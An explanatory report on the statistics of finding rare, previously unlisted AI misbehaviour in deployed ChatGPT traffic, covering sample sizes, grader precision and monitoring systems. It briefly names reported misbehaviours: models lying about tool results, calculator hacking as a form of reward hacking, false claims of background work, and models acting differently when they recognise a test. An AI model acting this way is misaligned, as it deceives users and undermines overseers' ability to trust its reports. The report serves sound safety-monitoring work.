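# Finding new kinds of AI misbehaviour in live traffic when they are very rare

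## What is being looked for, and in what data?

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, search samples of live traffic for misbehaviour. Live traffic consists of the conversations and agent runs that real users generate with a deployed model. In an agent run, the model uses software tools to open files, run commands and send requests over a network, sometimes for hundreds of steps, before it reports back. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to telling a user that work is going on in the background when none is.

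Some of these failures turn up hundreds of times in 100,000 responses, so even a modest sample will contain them. It is harder to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet and that occurs in only a few responses in every 100,000.

Developers' tests before release often miss new kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives several reasons. People usually write a test with a particular failure in mind, so test prompts concentrate on past failures, and each new kind of failure needs a new test. Models can also tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every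 group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT traffic.

In an undated post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI says that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, when the company saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

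Williams and colleagues propose to narrow the gap with deployment simulation. They take past real conversations, remove the last response and have an unreleased model write a new one. This puts the new model in realistic situations before release, but it cannot reproduce situations that arise only once people start using that model.

### Who examines the traffic

Developers mostly have other models read the traffic first and pass on what looks suspicious, because people could read only a small fraction of it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic, with people responding at the final stage. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers scan the model's internal activity, a model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating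 agent reconstructs what happened in the cases that still look suspicious.

These readers always see only part of the traffic. In their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information. They excluded temporary chats, employees' own use, Enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, and the coding agent Codex. They also excluded every conversation with a file attached, because their system could not process attachments. They note that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. A failure that occurs only when someone uploads a spreadsheet would be absent from that sample, however large it was.

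This report distinguishes between graders and audits. A grader is a model or rule that labels each response for one described failure. In the OpenAI study, the graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, each with written instructions for a single category, and each judged only the final assistant turn (one complete response by the model) of a conversation. An audit is an open-ended search of a sample for misbehaviour of any kind, so only an audit has a chance of finding failures that nobody has described in advance. For example, a grader for invented tool results would correctly return "no" for a response that contains none, even if the response harms the user in some unforeseen way.

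### Known and novel failure types

A known failure type is a kind of misbehaviour that somebody has already described and for which a detection procedure exists. A novel failure type fits no category on the list in use when monitoring began. Williams and colleagues similarly count a type as novel if a judge applying a rubric they fixed in advance cannot assign it to any listed category.

Whether a behaviour is new in this sense depends on how broad the entries are in the list it is compared with. The OpenAI list has an entry called "Lying About Tools", for responses that misstate what a tool returned or invent results from it. It also has an entry called "Calculator Hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Both mislead the user about tool use, so if the older list had contained one broad entry for that, calculator hacking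 would have counted as a new instance of a known type. OpenAI also calls it a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a model reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted, so a general entry for reward hacking would have covered it too.

How broadly a rubric defines each type of misbehaviour affects the measured rates. If a behaviour occurs in 6 responses per 100,000 and the rubric splits it into three equally common types, each type occurs in only 2 per 100,000 and is harder to find. With broader categories, fewer behaviours count as new. So when a developer reports that no new type exceeds some rate, the result depends partly on how broadly it drew its categories. The best protection is to fix the rubric before anyone looks at the data, so that nobody can widen an existing category to include an awkward discovery.

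### Incidence, and the unit behind it

Incidence is the share of sampled units in which a behaviour occurs. The unit may be a step, a response, a conversation, an agent run or a user, so a rate means little unless its unit is stated.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 3 of every 100,000 steps, and that every step carries this same chance independently of the others. A run of 1,000 steps then stays clean with probability

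(1 − 0.00003)^1000 ≈ 0.970,

so about 3% of runs contain at least one bad step. Someone who counts steps would call the behaviour very rare. Someone who counts runs would meet it in roughly one run out of 33.

The figure of 3% assumes that bad steps occur independently. The step rate fixes the average at 0.03 bad steps per run, so if bad steps cluster, they affect fewer runs. An agent that goes wrong once may well do so again in the same run. If each affected run contained ten bad steps, only 0.3% of runs would be affected. For runs of that length, 3% is therefore close to the most that this step rate allows, and the true share could be well below it. Converting a rate from one unit to another, such as from steps to runs, requires knowing how the failures cluster.

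OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows the same gap in real data. It estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the rate per user is seven times the rate per message. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, a ratio of five. These figures measure distress among users, not how often the model responded badly, but rates of misbehaviour depend on the unit in the same way.

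Williams and colleagues give their rates per 100,000 assistant turns, and each grader looked only at the last turn. When they report a rate of 3 per 100,000, the share of long conversations that contain the failure somewhere could therefore be several times higher than 3 in 100,000.

A rate of 3 per 100,000 responses is close to the lowest at which OpenAI's test on GPT-5.4 traffic expected to find a new type. Whether it is small depends on the traffic. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the number of messages at over 2.5 billion a day by mid-2025, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that figure, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. If each message draws one response, then

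2,500,000,000 × 3 ÷ 100,000 = 75,000 cases a day.

This estimate is probably too low by now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with the ChatGPT product lead Adam Fry, gives 1.2 billion for autumn 2026. If each user still sends as many messages, there would be about 4.3 billion messages and nearly 130,000 cases a day. Messages per user may also have increased. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

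These figures only illustrate scale, because no one has shown that a rate measured on one slice of traffic holds for all of it. Still, they are a reason for a developer to care about misbehaviour that appears, on average, three times in 100,000 responses.

### How often the examiner is wrong

The sensitivity of a grader or audit is the share of true cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The table shows an invented example in which a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% checks a sample of one million responses, where the incidence is 3 per 100,000.

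| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misbehaviour | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,970 | 999,970 |
| Total | 1,027 | 998,973 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 3% of this grader's flags are right, even though it catches nine cases in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless response in 1,000, because harmless responses are so much more common. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half the flags in the table to be right, the grader would need a false-positive rate of about 2.7 per 100,000, which is about 37 times lower than its current rate.

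Graders can evidently come close to that. Williams and colleagues used one to detect remarks by a model about being in an evaluation, and it flagged only 2.2 turns per 100,000 in GPT-5.4 traffic. Its false-positive rate on that traffic can hardly have been higher than this, since the total includes any false flags. The total doesn't show how many of the flags were correct.

### Three tasks

"Detecting" a rare failure can mean noticing that a new type of failure exists, identifying individual cases, or estimating how common the type is. A method may do well at one of these tasks and fail at another.

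An audit can discover a new type of misbehaviour even if it misses most instances of it. Suppose it recognises each instance only one time in five, independently. If the sample contains 30 instances, as in the table, the chance of missing all of them is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. One recognised case can be enough, provided that somebody sees that it fits no category on the list. But this calculation assumes that the audit can recognise the type at all. If the behaviour looks like good work to whatever is reading it, the audit will miss the whole type, however many instances the sample contains. This missed type is a different error from a missed instance, which is a single case that gets past an audit able to recognise others like it and which more data can make up for.

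Identifying individual cases matters when someone has to act on each one, to block a response or undo damage. The audit that was good enough for noticing the misbehaviour would miss about 24 of the 30 cases. The grader in the table finds far more of them, but someone would have to check 1,027 responses.

A developer can estimate how common a type of misbehaviour is without finding every case, but needs to know how often the grader errs. Using the table's figures, subtracting the 1,000 expected false flags from the 1,027 total and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the 30 true cases. If the false-positive rate is really 0.11% but the developer believes it is 0.10%, the same calculation gives about 141. The developer would still be right that the behaviour exists, but an error of one hundredth of a percentage point would make the estimate almost five times too high.

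Williams and colleagues registered their plan before they looked at the results. Under the plan, a new type of misbehaviour proposed during the audit goes to independent adjudication, which determines whether it falls outside the list. The researchers define a grader for the new type and count its occurrences in the sample only after it is approved. They similarly divide the coverage of a simulated deployment into a sample-size problem (having enough data for the misbehaviour to appear) and an auditing problem (having a method sensitive enough to find it). Collecting more traffic solves only the sample-size problem.

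## How many conversations must be examined before a new failure type is likely to show up?

A sample can reveal a new failure type only if the failure occurs somewhere in it. Suppose a developer draws N responses at random, each from a different conversation, and that a certain failure has an incidence of θ. A single response is then free of the failure with probability 1 − θ. If the draws are independent, the whole sample is free of it with probability

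(1 − θ)^N.

If a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 would contain no case about 74% of the time, and a sample of 100,000 would contain none about 5% of the time.

### The rule of three

The result for 100,000 responses is an instance of a general rule. To find the incidence at which a sample of size N has a 5% chance of containing no case, set the expression above equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

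N × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is very nearly −θ, so θ ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in a paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

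The rule can help in choosing a sample size. BMJ (2017) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious reaction in 1 patient in 1,000. A trial of this drug would need 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one reaction.

If none of n patients had a given reaction, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

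The upper limit is a worst case, and the true rate may be far below it. Drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues instead for a Bayesian estimate, which combines the zero count with what people already know about the risk. It objects that cautious upper limits may backfire when used in later decisions.

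A Bayesian estimate needs a starting assumption, called a prior, and even priors meant to carry no information can give different results. Suppose a sample of 700,000 conversations, roughly the number of GPT-5.4 conversations that Williams and colleagues examined, contains no case of some failure. Two common priors of this kind, the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior, give average estimates of 0.14 and 0.07 per 100,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43 per 100,000. The upper limit is more useful to a developer planning a search, who wants to know how common a failure could be and still not appear in the sample.

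### Requiring ten cases

At the limit set by the rule of three, the sample contains three cases on average and at least one with 95% probability. An audit may need more than one case to detect a new type, because a single odd response among 700,000 is easy to overlook or dismiss as a one-off. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type with at least ten cases in the sample, but this assumption, which they call perfect recall, needs separate evidence.

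To find the chance of reaching ten cases, one needs the distribution of K, the number of cases in the sample. With independent draws, K follows the binomial distribution. When N is large and θ is small, the Poisson distribution approximates this very closely and is simpler to work with. It depends only on the expected number of cases, λ = N × θ:

P(K = k) ≈ e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Adding up the terms from k = 0 to k = m − 1 gives the chance of seeing fewer than m cases:

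P(K < m) ≈ e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!).

For m = 1, only the first term, e^(−λ), remains. Setting it to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3, which is the rule of three again. For m = 10, the chance of seeing fewer than 10 cases falls to 5% only when λ reaches 15.7. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, that is an incidence of 2.24 per 100,000, about five times the limit for a single case.

An audit that needs ten cases of a failure type should plan for an expected number above ten. A type with an incidence of 1.43 per 100,000 would appear ten times on average in 700,000 responses, but the number varies between samples, and about 46% of them would contain nine cases or fewer. The table shows how the chance of reaching ten rises with the incidence.

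| Incidence per 100,000 responses | Expected cases in 700,000 | Chance of ten or more |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.43 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1.00 | 7 | 17% |
| 1.43 | 10 | 54% |
| 2.00 | 14 | 89% |
| 2.24 | 15.7 | 95% |
| 2.86 | 20 | 99.5% |

The chance of catching a failure type rises gradually with its incidence, so no incidence separates the types that the sample will catch from those it will miss. A type that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 conversations still has a good chance of appearing at least ten times in the sample. To set a threshold, the developer has to choose what chance is high enough for its purpose.

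### Allowing for several new types

When traffic contains several new failure types, the risk of missing at least one can be higher than the risk of missing any particular one. If ten new types were present, each with a 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 50%. The developer cannot know in advance how many new types the traffic contains, so Williams and colleagues set an upper bound, M, of ten before they looked at the data.

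They then divided the error budget among the types. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). If each of ten types has at most a 0.5% chance of falling short, the chance that any of them does is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, whether or not the types occur independently. The 0.5% allowance is only slightly stricter than the exact allowance for ten independent types, which would be 0.512% per type.

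The definition in the paper's appendix combines these steps. With α as the total error budget, the detectable-incidence threshold θ⋆ is the smallest incidence for which

Pr[Binomial(N, θ⋆) < m] ≤ α/M.

Written out in full, the condition is

Σ (from k = 0 to m − 1) of C(N, k) × θ⋆^k × (1 − θ⋆)^(N−k) ≤ α/M,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of N. The paper uses this exact binomial form. For a sample this large, the Poisson approximation gives the same threshold to three figures. One solves

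e^(−λ⋆) × (1 + λ⋆ + λ⋆²/2! + … + λ⋆^(m−1)/(m−1)!) = α/M

for λ⋆, the number of cases the sample must contain on average, and then divides by the sample size:

θ⋆ ≈ λ⋆/N.

With m = 10, M = 10 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.005 and λ⋆ is 20.0. Dividing λ⋆ by the sample size of 700,000 gives a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000. The next table shows how the threshold grows from the rule of three to this figure. Every row uses the same sample size and a total error budget of 5%.

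| Cases required (m) | New types allowed for (M) | Expected cases needed (λ⋆) | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The threshold depends far more on the number of cases required than on the number of types allowed for. If ten cases are required, allowing for ten types instead of one raises the threshold by 27%. If ten types are allowed for, requiring ten cases instead of one makes it 3.8 times as high. The pattern continues beyond the table. With ten types and ten cases, the threshold is 2.86 per 100,000. Allowing for 100 types would raise it to 3.39, while requiring 20 cases would raise it to 4.77.

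The chance of an unusually low count shrinks quickly as the expected count grows. Going from 15.7 expected cases to 20 cuts the chance of seeing fewer than ten from 5% to 0.5%, so a developer can look for ten times as many failure types with about the same overall chance of missing one. If the audit needs more cases (a higher m), the expected count must rise too, because it has to exceed m by a comfortable margin. A developer who wants to detect rarer failures from the same traffic therefore gains most by making the audit reliable with fewer cases.

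The bound of ten types is a guess, since undiscovered types can't be counted, but a wrong guess has a limited effect. The bound only has to hold for types at or above the threshold, so any number of rarer types could exist without affecting the calculation. If there were 50 new types at exactly 2.86 per 100,000, the chance that at least one fell short of ten cases could rise from 5% to as much as 25%, though each particular type would still have a 99.5% chance of reaching ten.

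Requiring ten cases also allows for an audit that misses most cases of a type it can recognise. If the audit had only a 26.5% chance of recognising each of the 20 cases expected at the threshold, independently of the others, it would recognise 5.3 on average. The chance of recognising none would be e^(−5.3), or 0.5%, the same risk per type as before. The threshold of 2.86 therefore holds for that audit too, if one recognised case is enough to establish the type.

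### Sample sizes for rarer failures

Since θ⋆ = λ⋆/N, a threshold of θ⋆ requires a sample of N = λ⋆/θ⋆ responses. A threshold ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many responses. The table gives rounded sample sizes under three requirements, all with an error budget of 5%.

| Threshold | One case, one type | One case, ten types | Ten cases, ten types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 53,000 | 200,000 |
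| 1 in 35,000 | 105,000 | 185,000 | 700,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 530,000 | 2 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 1.06 million | 4 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5.3 million | 20 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 53 million | 200 million |

ChatGPT produces enough traffic for even the largest of these samples. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 200 million responses would be 8% of one day's traffic, although privacy settings and other exclusions would reduce the supply. The obstacle is examining 200 million responses, which is 286 times as many as in an audit of 700,000.

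A smaller sample quickly becomes uninformative about the rarest failures. For example, OpenAI says that a run of one million conversations is unlikely to uncover a failure that occurs once in ten million. The expected number of cases in that run is 0.1, so the chance that it contains at least one is 9.5%.

Outside the largest consumer products, there may not be enough traffic. For a study of coding agents, Williams and colleagues had about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees, taken from the internal traffic for which they could recover the full state of the code. Under the requirement of ten cases and ten types, the threshold for that many runs would be 1 in 6,000. They also tested what outside researchers could do with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using 100,000 conversations for each model. The threshold there would be 1 in 5,000, seven times higher than for the GPT-5.4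 sample. Both thresholds are calculated here from the sample sizes and do not appear in the paper.

A large sample can also contain too few responses from a particular group of users. Suppose that 1% of the 700,000 responses, or 7,000, are in a certain language. A failure that occurs only in that language would have to affect one in 350 of those responses (286 per 100,000) to reach the overall threshold of 20 expected cases (2.86 per 100,000). So a developer who cares about a small group should draw extra responses from it and calculate a separate threshold.

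### OpenAI's figure of 1 in 200,000 messages

OpenAI's June 2026 post on deployment simulation says that in its experiments the method "can't be expected to measure behaviors" rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That is 0.5 per 100,000, about a sixth of the 2.86 threshold. The post does not explain where the number comes from.

The most likely source is the size of the simulations. Williams and colleagues list about 200,000 conversations for each of the three deployments before GPT-5.4. They used conversations from one of these, GPT-5.2, to simulate the behaviour of GPT-5.4, and they report 224,000 simulated items in a chart comparing simulated with real traffic. In a sample of 200,000, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 200,000 conversations would appear once on average and would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once. A simulation of that size would usually contain no examples of a much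 rarer behaviour.

The published forecasts are consistent with this explanation. Williams and colleagues used (K + ½)/(N + 1) as the forecast when K of N simulated responses showed the behaviour, to avoid forecasts of exactly zero. With N at 200,000, the forecast would be 0.25 per 100,000 for a behaviour that never appeared, 0.75 for one that appeared once, and 1.25 for one that appeared twice. The forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, so it was probably based on about two simulated cases.

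The figure of 1 in 200,000 might also have come from applying the rule of three to 700,000 responses, which gives 1 in 234,000, and then rounding. This fits less well, because the 700,000 conversations were live GPT-5.4 traffic and OpenAI's remark concerns simulation.

Whichever source is right, a behaviour at 1 in 200,000 is well below the threshold for finding new types. A grader may be able to count a known failure that appears only once or twice, if it recognises those cases. But a new type that rare would appear an average of 3.5 times in 700,000 responses, and would reach ten cases in only about one sample out of 300. A simulation of 200,000 responses, held to the standard of ten cases and ten types, would have a threshold of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's two figures therefore do not conflict, but its audit could not be expected to discover a new type at an incidence of 1 in 200,000.

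### Cases clustered by user

The calculations so far assume independent draws. Real failures tend to cluster, since a person who asks for the same kind of help every day may trigger the same failure every day. Whether this clustering matters depends on how the developer draws the sample.

If the developer draws responses uniformly at random from all those produced in a given period, clustering matters little, because each draw has the same chance of being a bad response even if a handful of users account for all the bad ones. Williams and colleagues describe drawing user turns uniformly for their simulations, and they also assume independent draws from live traffic in their threshold formula.

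Clustering does matter when the developer selects users first and then takes many responses from each. This can be useful, for example to follow how a model treats the same person over several weeks. But once the developer has examined several responses to one user, further responses to that user add less information than the same number of responses to new users would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each selected user contributes b responses, then

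design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

and

effective sample size = N / design effect.

ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the responses to a single user are. For a rare failure, it is very nearly the probability that, when one response to a user shows the failure, another randomly chosen response to the same user does too. The effective sample size equals the number of responses if ρ is 0, because the responses are then independent, and falls to the number of users if ρ is 1, because each user's responses are then either all bad or all good.

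As an example, take 35,000 users with 20 responses each, which again makes 700,000. Suppose that the failure affects only a few users, and that for them it occurs in one response out of five, so ρ is about 0.2. The design effect is

1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8,

and the effective sample size is about 146,000. Using that number in place of N raises the threshold from 2.86 to 13.7 per 100,000.

This substitution is a cautious approximation because it in effect requires ten independent cases, although ten responses might come from three or four users. For this example, one can also calculate the threshold directly by treating the number of affected users in the sample as a Poisson variable. If the ten cases must come from ten different users, the threshold is 11.6 per 100,000. If any ten responses will do, it is 5.6, still about twice the value for independent draws. The stricter count is better when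 a developer wants to know whether a failure is widespread, because ten bad responses to one person may all have the same unusual cause.

The loss is larger when some users contribute many more responses than others. The formula then needs a weighted average in place of b, calculated by dividing the sum of the users' squared response counts by the total number of responses. Suppose 900 users contribute 10 responses each and 100 users contribute 110 each. The plain average is 20 per user, but the weighted average is 65 because most of the responses come from the heavy users. With ρ at 0.2, the design effect rises from 4.8 to 13.8. Capping the number of responses taken from any one user avoids much of this loss.

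If an agent misbehaves either at every step of a run or at none, 700,000 steps from 700 runs provide only 700 independent observations. By the rule of three, a failure could affect 1 run in 234 and still have a 5% chance of being absent from the sample.

Even a uniform sample gives independent draws only from the period it covers. If a few heavy users cause most cases of a failure, its incidence may change sharply when they leave or similar users arrive. Williams and colleagues found that, in the median of their known categories, the weekly rate varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that variation. A threshold calculated from two weeks of traffic therefore applies to later traffic only if incidence stays stable.

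## How does measuring a known failure differ from finding an unknown one?

A developer who has a description of a failure can count it at rates where an audit might miss it. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness (remarks in the model's reasoning that it is in an evaluation) at 2.2 per 100,000 conversations. If that rate comes from all 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, it corresponds to about 15 flags, which gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.5 per 100,000. A new type of failure at the same rate would be below the detectable-incidence threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, so a developer whose audit found nothing could not rule it out with the stated confidence.

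A description also lets us compare models, because the same grader can read each model's responses. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.2 was 10.3 per 100,000, or about 21 flags in 200,000 conversations. The rate therefore fell by a factor of 4.7, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 9 from sampling error alone. The simulation of GPT-5.4 had forecast 2.7.

These rates depend on the grader as well as the model. Elsewhere in the study, a separate monitor checked production traffic for cases where GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated. It flagged 18 per 100,000, while the grader had flagged 10.3. The definitions and samples may have differed a little, but the gap is a good reason to use the same grader, with unchanged instructions, when comparing models.

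Experts can check a grader for a known failure against cases they have labelled themselves, but they can't prepare such cases for a type of failure that nobody has thought of. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest checks for known failures. A language model labels a daily sample of content for violations of a given policy. Before relying on those labels, Pinterest compares them with a "gold set" labelled by specialists. Afterwards, people relabel a random part of each day's sample to detect drift in the model's labelling.

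Pinterest also samples more heavily where violations are likely. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the system samples high-scoring items more often, then gives them correspondingly less weight in the final calculation to keep the estimated rate unbiased. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. The same method could make an unknown failure harder to find, because models built around known problems may give it a low risk score, leaving it out of most samples.

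### What rarity does to a grader

At 3 per 100,000, the grader in the earlier example, with its sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, would flag about 19 of the 21 cases expected in 700,000 responses, together with 700 harmless responses. The share of flags that are right is the grader's precision, and it follows from Bayes' rule. With s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and θ for the incidence,

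precision = s × θ / (s × θ + f × (1 − θ)).

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out the same formula, which epidemiologists use for medical tests. They call the result the positive predictive value, and here it is 2.6%. The table shows how it changes with the false-positive rate, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
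|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 700 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 70 | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19 | 7 | 73% |
| 1 in 1 million | 19 | 0.7 | 96% |

Higher sensitivity would barely improve precision. A grader that caught all 21 cases but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would still have a precision of only 2.9%. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest, where they write the labelling instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while holding sensitivity above a minimum. They note that at an incidence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. At an incidence of 3 per 100,000, that false-positive rate is 33 times the incidence, and a developer who reported the share of flagged responses as the incidence would report 103 per 100,000.

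### Correcting the rate

Subtracting the expected false flags, as in the earlier example, is the idea behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that flags come from two sources. If p is the share of responses flagged, then

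p = s × θ + f × (1 − θ),

and solving for the incidence gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the example, p is 0.001027, so the corrected incidence is 0.000027 / 0.899, or 3 per 100,000. This is correct only because the example uses the average number of flags. In a real sample, that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 27, which is more than the 19 true flags. Even a developer who knew both error rates exactly would get a 95% interval from −5.4 to 11.4 per 100,000, and in about a quarter of samples the estimate would be negative.

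In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates too. In the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, the uncertainty about the false-positive rate contributes

f × (1 − f) × (1 − θ)² / (r × (s − f)²),

where r is the number of responses known to be harmless on which someone has tested the grader. With 10,000 of them, this term alone gives a standard error of 35 per 100,000, more than ten times the incidence. Reducing it to 0.3 per 100,000 would take nearly 140 million checked responses, or about 200 times the sample whose rate the developer wanted to know. Uncertainty about the sensitivity matters much less. If someone has tested the grader on 100 true cases, it adds a standard error of about 0.1 per 100,000.

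Researchers had this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they tested residents of Santa Clara county, California, for antibodies. Of 3,330 people, 50 tested positive, and the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimated the prevalence at 1.89%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concluded that the data were compatible even with a prevalence of zero, if the false-positive rate was high enough. The grader example is harder, because the share of positives and the false-positive rate differ by less than 3%, whereas in Santa Clara the share of positives was about three times the estimated false-positive rate.

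Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so after using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from different peer reviews were similar. The model had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any measured share below 3.2% became zero. Each replacement is sensible, but together they bias the average upward, because they raise the lowest estimates without lowering any that are too high. The simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) show this bias when both the prevalence and the test's specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) are low. In the grader example, replacing negative estimates with zero would raise the average estimate from 3.0 to 3.6 per 100,000.

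Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, before trusting any corrected estimate. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. This is good advice for the case Fiedler studies, the accuracy of models on exam questions, where right and wrong answers are both common. When failures are rare, however, a high J doesn't ensure a precise estimate. The grader in the example has a J of 0.899, well above the highest value in Fiedler's case study (0.67), but its corrected estimate is still too imprecise to use.

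### Checking the flagged responses

A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by having someone read the 719 flagged responses. If the reader makes no mistakes, 19 real cases remain. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the same estimate of 3 per 100,000, but the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 4.7. At five minutes per response, the reading takes 60 hours.

A second model could check the flags more cheaply. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 17 true and 7 false flags remain, and precision rises from 2.6% to 71%. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, because the second model also discards some real cases.

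The second model may not achieve a false-positive rate as low as 1%, however, because the 700 harmless responses are the ones the first grader wrongly flagged. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest are typically borderline under the policy and rarely innocuous. If the second model also flagged 20% of the 700, precision would be only 11%. It would probably do better if it were given information the first grader lacked, such as the whole conversation or tool-use logs.

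Human reviewers also make mistakes. In two policy areas at Pinterest, a single reviewer's false-positive rate was 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote of three reviewers. The single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% and 1.3% of the harmless items in the two test sets.

No second stage can recover the cases that the first grader missed, and even estimating their number is hard. In the example, about two missed cases lie among more than 699,000 unflagged responses, so a random sample of 10,000 of these would contain 0.03 cases on average. Dobi and colleagues advise measuring a labeller's errors on a sample drawn in the same way as the main one, because hand-picked examples can be misleading. A developer can do this for false positives. To measure sensitivity when cases are this rare, however, the developer has to use cases collected or constructed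 in some other way, and these may be easier to detect than the ones in real traffic.

### Noticing a change

Developers often want to know whether a new model does something more often than the old one. Suppose the incidence doubles from 3 to 6 per 100,000. The developer accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change in either direction when there is none (two-sided significance), and wants an 80% chance of noticing the doubling (power). The number of responses needed from each model is approximately

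n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (θ₁ + θ₂) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance and power. For the doubling,

n = 7.84 × 0.00009 / 0.00003² = 784,000.

The old model would then produce about 24 cases and the new one about 47. Smaller changes need far more data, and changes in more common failures need far less, as the next table shows.

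| Change in incidence per 100,000 | Responses needed per model |
|---|---:|
| 3 to 4.5 | 2.6 million |
| 3 to 6 | 784,000 |
| 3 to 15 | 98,000 |
| 30 to 60 | 78,000 |

With the 200,000 GPT-5.2 and 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations that Williams and colleagues had, the chance of detecting this doubling would be about even.

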